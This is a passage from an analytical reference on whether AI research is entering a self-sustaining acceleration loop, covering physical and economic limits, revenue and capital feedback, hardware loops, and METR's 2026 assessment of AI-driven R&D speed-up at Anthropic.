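Cooling the chips would not reduce the minimum energy a site needs to erase a bit. At 150 kelvin, erasing a bit takes half as much energy as at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would then use as much electricity as the chips, which cancels the entire saving. When Jafari and colleagues calculate their ceiling, they wrongly assume that a site could have both the lowest possible temperature and the best possible cooling efficiency. They also consider limits on memory and communication speed, which can constrain computing in practice, and two more physical limits on storing and processing information, which are even further from current hardware than Landauer's limit.

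Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's limit to argue that capped power can rule out a blow-up. A fixed power supply limits the number of bits that can be erased per second. Multiplying that limit by the most capability one erased bit can add gives a maximum for effective effort, Z. Capability then stays finite at every date if q is at most one. But they also find that capability can blow up on fixed resources if the algorithmic part, q + γξ, is above one. Both results can hold only if algorithms eventually stop increasing the capability gained per operation.

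Such a limit probably exists, but nobody knows where it is, and measuring today's systems would not reveal it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a ceiling based on today's gain per operation could be too low by a factor of three a year from now. Capping power limits how many operations a laboratory can perform, but better algorithms can still achieve more with those operations.

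## Whether capability pays for its own inputs

Chips, buildings and electricity belong to the self-improvement loop only to the extent that better AI brings in the money to buy them. AI developers have been buying compute very rapidly, but investors may be paying for growth that revenue from better AI does not yet cover.

### From capability to compute

A better model brings in more income from customers or attracts more funding from investors. The developer spends part of this money on chips and buildings. Once the chips have power and network connections, they provide usable compute, which the developer uses in a larger training run to produce an even better model.

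If training compute is the only resource, the loop sustains itself without better algorithms when the product of the elasticities of all its steps exceeds one. This product is the income term for training compute in the three-part condition. On the e^ECI scale, capability has an elasticity of about 6.5 to training compute, so the product of the other elasticities must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154. If money turned into usable compute one-for-one, each extra ECI point would have to raise income by about 17 per cent for the loop to break even. The next table shows this case.

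| Step | Break-even elasticity | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to income or funding | 0.154 | competition, adoption, investors' confidence |
| Income or funding to capital spending | 1 | staff costs, the cost of serving customers, debt |
| Capital spending to chips and buildings | 1 | shortages, cheaper chips |
| Chips and buildings to usable compute | 1 | construction delays, lack of power |
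| Usable compute to capability | 6.5 | a different scaling law |

Other combinations would also work. If a chip shortage lowered the third elasticity to 0.8, for example, the first would have to rise to 0.19.

In the first step, much of the benefit of better AI goes to users rather than developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which people said how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots. By that measure, the value to users, beyond what they paid, was substantially larger than the companies' revenues. Prices also fall quickly. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that spending on AI compute in the United States grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000 per cent. At those rates, spending rose by only about 0.29 per cent for each one per cent increase in output.

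Investor funding complicates the second step. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that income could also mean a developer's whole budget, including money it raises. But company accounts do not separate the funding a new model attracts from the funding investors would have provided anyway.

Delays affect the later steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to pay for growth in stages, such as tenfold increases, checking the returns before they continue. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the lead time. If one tenfold increase took two years, the next took three and the one after that took four, compute would grow 3.2-fold a year, then 2.2-fold,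 then 1.8-fold.

### The capital equation

Jafari and colleagues describe reinvestment with an equation for capital, K:

dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK − χ(I).

The first two terms, for reinvested earnings and depreciation, are the same as in the A2 case study. The third, χ(I), is the cost of deploying AI and complying with rules, and it rises with capability.

Capability therefore appears in this equation only as an expense, so better AI slows the growth of capital and never speeds it up. The equation can describe capital that generates more capital, but not capability that pays for its own inputs.

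Acceleration requires ζ to exceed one, meaning that doubling capital more than doubles reinvested earnings. Capital must also start above a critical level. Without the χ term, capital's growth rate is rK^(ζ−1) − δ. If ζ is 1.5, r is 0.2 and δ is 0.3, capital shrinks by 10 per cent a year when K is 1, holds steady at 2.25, and grows by 10 per cent a year at 4 and 30 per cent at 9. In their case study, Jafari and colleagues instead require r to exceed δ. That guarantees growth only if capital starts at one unit or more, and the choice of unit is arbitrary.

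A company might have a ζ above one for a while, because it can spread the fixed cost of training a model over more customers. To explain where ζ comes from, Jafari and colleagues replace the first term with profits and outside finance:

dK/dt = sΠ + (1 − κ)F − δK − χ(I), with F ≤ mK.

Here Π is profit, s the share of profit that the company reinvests, F outside finance, κ the cost of that finance and m the limit that lenders set relative to capital. If m is 0.5, κ is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, borrowing can support growth of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2, or 25 per cent a year, before deployment costs. This percentage does not change as the company grows, because the limit rises only in proportion to capital, so borrowing can support exponential growth but cannot make the growth rate rise over time.

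Jafari and colleagues' conclusion that capital grows at most exponentially in the long run also requires profit to rise no faster than capital. They assume diminishing returns to compute, energy, data and labour, which ensures this only if capability stays fixed. Their proof therefore rules out acceleration through profits by leaving out the feedback in which capital raises capability and capability raises profit. Suppose profit is proportional to K^0.7 × I^0.5, where K is capital and I is capability. With fixed capability, doubling capital raises profit by 62 per cent. If capability rises in proportion to capital, profit is proportional to K^1.2, and doubling capital raises it by 130 per cent.

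Rising supply prices weaken the loop more reliably. In the same model the price of compute is

p = p₀(1 + bQ^x),

where Q is the worldwide rate of orders, and b and x are positive. When orders are large, a budget B buys an amount proportional to B^(1/(1+x)). If x is 0.25, the elasticity of purchases to the budget is 0.8. If x is 1, it is 0.5, and doubling the budget buys only 41 per cent more. The model also includes adjustment costs, which rise more than in proportion to the speed of building.

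Recent growth suggests that compute can rise more than proportionally with capital, contrary to a theorem by Jafari and colleagues. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that raw compute capacity in the United States grew by over 200 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. A threefold rise in capacity for a 2.4-fold rise in spending gives an elasticity of about 1.25. The theorem excludes this because in its equations a dollar always buys the same amount of computing at a given level of demand, whereas in practice chips keep improving. Those improvements strengthen the loop only if AI, or the money it earns, helped to cause them.

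### What developers earn and what firms spend

Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. The latest figures for the two leading developers are uncertain. Reuters reported in August 2026, from a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Annualised figures project recent sales over a full year, so they can overstate what a company earns in a year if growth stops.

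Capital spending is much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In 2026 it should exceed $800 billion and surpass the five firms' operating cash flow for the first time.

| Quantity | Recent growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
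| AI companies' revenue | about 3-fold a year | few observations, and large differences between companies |
| Capital spending of the five firms | about 2-fold from 2025 to 2026 | the 2026 figure is a projection and includes spending unrelated to AI |
| US spending on AI compute | over 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025 | a constructed estimate, not a published total |
| World stock of AI chips | about 3.3-fold a year | does not show who paid or why |

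Investors probably finance most of this growth, though nobody has measured the exact share. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI laboratories' budgets are funded more by investors' expectations than by current revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, at the reported rates, is about a sixth of the five firms' capital spending, and the two companies also have to pay their staff and run their models out of it. The five firms also have large older businesses, such as advertising and online retail, that would be profitable even without recent gains in AI.

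Outside finance is becoming more important. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures, private loans and companies set up to own a single project. These arrangements raise more money than technology firms could from their own cash flow. They also add debt, make some obligations hard to see and leave investors exposed if chips become obsolete sooner than expected. This funding could fall quickly after a disappointing model, so it may respond more strongly to setbacks in capability than to gains.

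Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly a third of which goes on property and power infrastructure rather than chips. Local opposition has stopped some of these projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The $85 billion is about a tenth of what the five firms expect to spend in 2026 alone, so the cancellations have so far been small relative to total spending.

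### An estimate for the developers' loop

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took revenue in August 2026 to have risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Its elasticity to e^ECI is then ln 10 / 15, or 0.15. Multiplying by the compute slope gives

0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1.0,

which is the threshold for this loop alone. The result is easier to understand in steps of ten. Tenfold compute adds about 15 points, 15 points go with tenfold revenue, and tenfold revenue would pay for tenfold compute.

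This combines two separate estimates and doesn't measure the loop itself. The ECI and revenue have both risen over time, so their ratio doesn't show that one caused the other. Suppose revenue had always tripled each year. Since April 2024 the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, which would give an elasticity of 0.08 and a loop strength of 0.51. Before then it rose only about half as fast, so the same revenue growth would give a strength of nearly one. If revenue really responded to capability, it should have grown faster when the ECI did.

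Revenue also grows as customers discover what existing models can do, connect them to their software and train their staff. At the recent pace of the ECI, the AI Futures Project's ratio implies that revenue grows 8.6-fold a year. If adoption of existing models alone would have doubled revenue each year, capability accounts for a 4.3-fold rise, and the strength falls to about 0.7. This correction could be too large, because better models also encourage adoption.

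A developer may also gain revenue by taking it from a competitor. Suppose two companies each earn $50 billion, and a better model lets the first take $5 billion from the second. The first company's revenue rises by 10 per cent, but the industry's total is unchanged. If both companies had released equally good models, neither might have gained anything. Better models could therefore raise one company's revenue enough to finance its own growth for a time, even if they could not do so for the industry as a whole.

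The estimate also assumes that compute grows in proportion to income. With the supply elasticity of 0.8 from the earlier example, a strength of 1.0 would fall to 0.8. It would fall further if a developer had to spend a growing share of its revenue on serving customers. Cheaper chips would raise the estimate. Investors could also raise it, but only while they kept increasing the amount they provided per extra dollar of revenue. If that ratio stayed constant, however high, funding would grow only as fast as revenue.

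The calculation is a reason to take the money loop seriously, because a strength near one is substantial. But plausible changes to a single assumption move the estimate from about 0.5 to 1, so it cannot show that AI already pays for its own acceleration.

### The limit set by the whole economy

A company's revenue can grow faster than the economy only by taking a larger share of it. In symbols, revenue is Y = zG, where G is gross domestic product (GDP) and z is the company's share, and therefore

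ε(Y|I) = ε(z|I) + ε(G|I).

The share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains in capability must eventually stop raising it. From then on, the loop depends on how much AI raises total output.

AI's effect on output is small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If the ECI rises by 42 points in that time, their forecast implies that the elasticity of output to e^ECI is about 0.0002 and the strength of the loop through training compute is 0.001. The estimate for developers' revenue was about 800 times as large.

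Even much more optimistic growth forecasts leave the loop's strength far below one. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep rising explosively but consider annual growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. If AI caused all of that 5 per cent growth, the loop's strength would be only about 0.02 at the recent pace of the ECI. For the strength to reach one, output would have to grow more than eightfold a year.

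Investors seem to expect larger gains. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Wachter calculates that productivity would have to rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 for the last dollar of AI investment to break even. If that gain arrived with the next 50 ECI points, the strength of the economy-wide loop would be about 0.13. However, the 2.7 figure reflects what investors must believe, and investors have been wrong before. The economist Daron Acemoglu earlier estimated that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

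Spending on data centres has itself raised GDP, separately from any effect of AI on productivity. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that American GDP was 0.2 to 0.3 per cent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had followed its earlier trend. Building something useless would have had the same immediate effect, so we can infer little from this about whether AI makes the economy more productive.

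The developers' share of the economy can still grow. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $135 billion is less than half a per cent of the $30 trillion American economy. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach 9 per cent of today's GDP in under three years. Talking Points Memo's *Yet More …* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Americans would have to spend about that share on AI in 2032, as much as they spend on food, to cover the industry's investment. After about five years, the revenue would equal the entire present economy, so a rising share can sustain the loop for several years but not for decades.

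Capital spending faces the same limit. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American buildout will average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's railway, electrification or telecommunications booms took. Three doublings would raise that share to 29 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues list this limit among the main arguments against acceleration. They cite forthcoming work by Basil Halperin, a co-author, on the possibility that productivity grows too slowly to support continued investment and AI developers "run out of GDP".

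Forecasters already expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies to level off as a share of American GDP. Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast* reports an investment firm's reading of consensus forecasts, in which the share rises from 1.4 per cent in 2025 to about 3 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029. If the share then stays constant, spending will grow only as fast as GDP. If GDP grows by 5 per cent a year in cash terms and each dollar buys 1.25 to 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, purchases of compute would grow 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* also expects compute to grow more slowly than its earlier rate of about fivefold a year, and thinks the slowdown has probably already begun.

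GATE, the economic model that counts energy as part of the price of compute, models the economy-wide loop. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and the model calculates how much of that output is invested in more compute. Adjustment costs slow that investment. Growth in the model can therefore exceed today's only if automation raises output enough to pay for the next round of investment, and there is less evidence for this step than for any other.

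### Better chips and more chip factories

AI could also make each dollar buy more compute. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds two hardware loops to the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes chip-printing machines). In the chip production loop, AI and robots also mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories.

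The chip technology loop is a modern version of Solomonoff's. Forethought uses a return of about five, in line with the earlier estimate for AI chips. That figure covers all inputs to hardware research, but AI would supply only the intellectual work, not the laboratories and test equipment. If one per cent more intellectual work raised total research input by c per cent, the return to that work would be 5c. This would exceed one if c were above 0.2, but the margin would shrink as chips approached physical limits.

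The argument for the chip production loop is simpler. Twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new ones, which gives an exponent of one. Any improvement in the robots would push the exponent above one, while scarce land or minerals would push it below. Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce materials. That evidence comes from economies run by people, and nobody has yet observed a factory system that reproduces itself without human labour.

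| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Main delay | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | months, to train new models | about 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | about 65% | many months, to adapt factories and make new chips | about 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | about 80% | years, to build factories | about 5 factors of ten |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 per cent for all three loops. It calls these numbers very rough. They apply after AI has fully automated the work and leave out human obstacles such as regulation, so they are not forecasts.

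The delays within each loop also vary. Factories can often start making a new Nvidia design without much delay, but new ASML machines have to be built and installed before factories can use them. Forethought expects AI to automate the quicker steps first and then help shorten the slower ones.

The ceilings are high compared with recent growth. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would take about 21 years to use up the eleven factors of ten in the two hardware loops. Six of these are in chip technology, but the current kind of chip can provide only about two of them, and the rest would require hardware close to Landauer's limit. The other five are in chip production and assume that chip makers could eventually use the energy available on Earth. Capturing all the sun's output would add about nine more.

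In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology together are too weak to sustain acceleration, and AI progress speeds up only once robots can build chip factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, and effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster. The economy-wide limit would rise at the same time, because robots that build factories add to GDP as well as to the supply of chips.

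## What the combined estimates say about the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues used the estimates available in mid-2026 to calculate roughly how strong the core loop was. Their measure, which has to exceed one, is the product of the return to research, the effect of capability on research effort and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability.

They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which makes the return to research ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the effect of efficiency on capability they used the slope of 6.5 from Epoch's data. They had almost no evidence on the effect of capability on research effort, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

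1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154.

They express this as a 15 per cent rise in research effort for each ECI point, though 0.154 compounded is nearer 17 per cent. In terms of doublings, a slope of 6.5 means that doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. With a return of one, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice the research effort, so the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort.

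Recent experience suggests a weaker effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the technical report published with a model) said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9 per cent a point. The strength of the loop is then

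(ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The comparison also mixes two models, because the staff rated Mythos Preview but the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strength would be 0.45.

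If the self-feedback of efficiency is 0.5, a strength of 0.56 corresponds to a feedback exponent of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56, or 0.78.

### How far the result can move

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its calculations are this reference's own, as are those in the rest of this section unless a source is named.

| Assumption | Return to research | Effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
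|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |
| Tenfold, with the slope refitted to the ECI record | 2.1 | 13% | 0.67 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.28 |
| AI makes staff four times as productive, but staff are a third of research effort | 1.0 | 15% | 0.19 |

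Only the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth changes the conclusion, and it is inconsistent with the other estimates. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so tenfold efficiency gains would make effective compute grow 45-fold a year. At a slope of 6.5, the best score would rise by about 25 ECI points a year, but it has risen by 14 to 16. To match 14 points a year with tenfold gains, the slope has to be about 3.7, which lowers the strength of the loop to 0.67.

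The original calibration is also slightly too fast, at 17 points a year. If the slope and the growth of compute are both right, 14 points a year implies that efficiency grows only 1.9-fold a year. The return to research is then 0.59 and the strength of the loop is 0.33. At 16 points a year, the strength is 0.49.

The last row matters most for interpreting surveys. Cunningham and colleagues point out that research output rises by less than researchers' productivity, because human labour is only part of research. If staff account for a third of research effort and experimental compute for the rest, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

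Reinvested income, by contrast, would strengthen the loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave reinvestment out of their calibration, partly because they expect those loops to be slower. A core loop of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from reinvested income to reach 1, and developers' revenue would provide that if the rough estimate of 0.5 to 1 is right.

Todd gives more recent revenue figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's rising share of the total increases the combined growth rate even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is growing faster than before, because Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

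### How much AI helps researchers

The calibration depends heavily on self-reported productivity, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did a random selection of their usual tasks with AI tools and the rest without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to IBM's article on the trial, *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent.

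Most participants in the trial used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is also evidence about the start of the 16-point comparison. If AI slowed people down by that much in early 2025 and made them four times as productive by April 2026, the gain over the period was more than fourfold, and the strength of the loop was 0.63. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust the fourfold figure, but if that figure is right, it is also a reason to raise the estimate of the loop's strength slightly.

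Later surveys report much larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model in October 2026 said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

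Taken at face value, a doubling within a few months could put the loop at its threshold. If the two polls were four months apart and Anthropic's models improved at 14 points a year, the models gained 4.7 points between polls and the strength was 0.97. If they improved twice as fast, they gained 9.3 points during the same doubling and the strength was only 0.48.

However, METR considers these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff answered informally on Slack with little effort, and individual gains are not the same as gains for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The estimated gain also depends on which average is used. In the LessWrong comment thread *wunan's shortform*, wunan mentions an Anthropic system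 card in which the gains reported by heavy users had a median of twofold but a mean of more than threefold.

Code output is a more objective measure, but it is harder to convert into an estimate of research productivity. Anthropic reports that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa tries to infer researchers' productivity from this figure. If coding originally took half of their time and every project needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers now write far more code for each unit of other work. Some of the extra code may replace careful thought, for instance when engineers test many ideas instead of choosing among them, and some may be worth very little. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree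 with parts of the analysis.

The cost-share method doesn't use surveys. It multiplies κ, which measures how far better models can make up for fewer copies, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. An Epoch AI study from 2023 implies that κ is between 0.15 and 0.3 on the e^ECI scale. If κ is 0.3, laboratories would have to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI researchers for the product to reach 0.154. If κ is 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

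OpenAI reported that coding inference's share of its research compute rose 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1 per cent at the start. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the strength of the loop would be at most 0.1 × 0.3 × 6.5, or about 0.2. But the estimates of κ are old and combine two studies of different tasks, so they may not apply to models that can work alone for hours.

### How much of the work AI does

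Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead measures AI's role in the company's AI research and development. Its scale, which Epoch AI developed, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

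This shows a rapid rise in automation but gives little direct evidence about the exponent. If the 26 per cent took no human time, people moved to the remaining work, and the mix of tasks stayed the same, output would rise by about 35 per cent. It could rise by more if AI also sped up the other tasks, or by less if supervision took much time. To estimate the loop, we would need to know how much more research each further gain in capability produced.

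Anthropic derives the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. A steep rise in the index could partly come from a change in what staff write down or how a model reads it.

### Whether progress has accelerated

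If AI is making research much more productive, capabilities should improve faster. The best public ECI score has risen steadily since September 2024, without speeding up. But that score covers only models that companies have tested publicly, and laboratories use newer ones internally.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal test scores, training records and computing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

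METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. A research breakthrough, new data or faster hiring may have started the speed-up but would not easily explain why it has lasted.

If compute growth didn't change, better algorithms and data must account for the entire speedup. Suppose Anthropic's compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and efficiency had been tripling each year. For overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold a year, far above any published estimate.

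As 80,000 Hours reports, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a single jump in ability. On his reading, the test scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast as before once that jump is allowed for, and efficiency would have to grow only about 8.5-fold a year. But the scores are not METR's main evidence, and METR says that the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version made it take the twofold estimate more seriously.

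These redactions make METR's conclusion hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also says AI is speeding up the company's research, but it is hard to say exactly how much.

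METR lists reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It might be too high because Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, because the tests favour tasks with checkable answers, or because causes other than AI played a larger part. It might be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, so some of it may be catching up. That would also help explain how Anthropic could speed up while the public frontier advanced at a steady rate.

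### What a doubled pace implies for the loop

A pace twice as fast does not require a loop strong enough to sustain acceleration. Suppose compute, staff and other outside inputs keep growing at constant rates, and let S be the strength of the core loop. The progress they produce makes AI a better researcher, which adds S times as much progress again. That progress adds S² times the original amount, and so on. When S is below one, the pace eventually settles at

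1 + S + S² + … = 1 / (1 − S)

times what it would have been without the loop.

| Pace compared with no loop | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| 1.4 times | 0.29 |
| 1.9 times | 0.47 |
| 2.3 times | 0.56 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |

METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3, is consistent with a loop well below its threshold. So the finding that the pace doubled and the calibration's 0.56 are more consistent than they seem. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the extra speed, the pace without it would have been 1.2 times the old pace, and the doubling would imply a loop strength of 0.40.

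But the table applies only once the pace has settled, which could take more than a year. A loop with a strength of 1.1 would also pass through a twofold pace as it accelerated, so a single measurement isn't enough to tell whether the pace has settled. If the pace is still rising, the table understates the loop's strength.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for pace, which is crossed when AI-assisted research has doubled the speed at which capabilities improve. In August the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but 80,000 Hours says that METR got 1.97, just below the threshold, from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

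Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model has probably not met it. Meeting the threshold would show that research had become about twice as fast, but not that it would keep accelerating if outside inputs stopped growing.

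### Whether the loop is getting stronger

The 0.56 is an average over 16 ECI points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of capability on research to increase as models improve. GPT-5 raised research productivity over GPT-4 by much more than GPT-2 did over GPT-1. If the fourfold gain consisted of one doubling over the first ten points and another over the last six, the strength of the loop would have risen from 0.45 to 0.75. If the second doubling took only the last four points, the latest strength would be 1.13, but the average would still be 0.56.

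The evidence is consistent with the loop getting stronger, but none of it measures the increase. Claude's share of leading roles in research grew quickly between February and August. METR was told that people still make the most important contributions, with AI's help, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It found no shortage of ideas, compute or data likely to stop progress within 12 months. However, it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion.

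The speed-up also surprised people who follow the subject closely. In an August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, research does not reach METR's estimated twofold speed-up until early 2027.

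Anthropic's future figures will be harder to interpret because the company has begun deliberately slowing the loop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The company finished training three internal models between July and October, so 14 days could be a large part of the time between models. Outsiders cannot verify either delay. If they are real, they will lower the measured pace without making better models less useful to researchers, so a slower 2027 at Anthropic would not by itself show that the loop had weakened.
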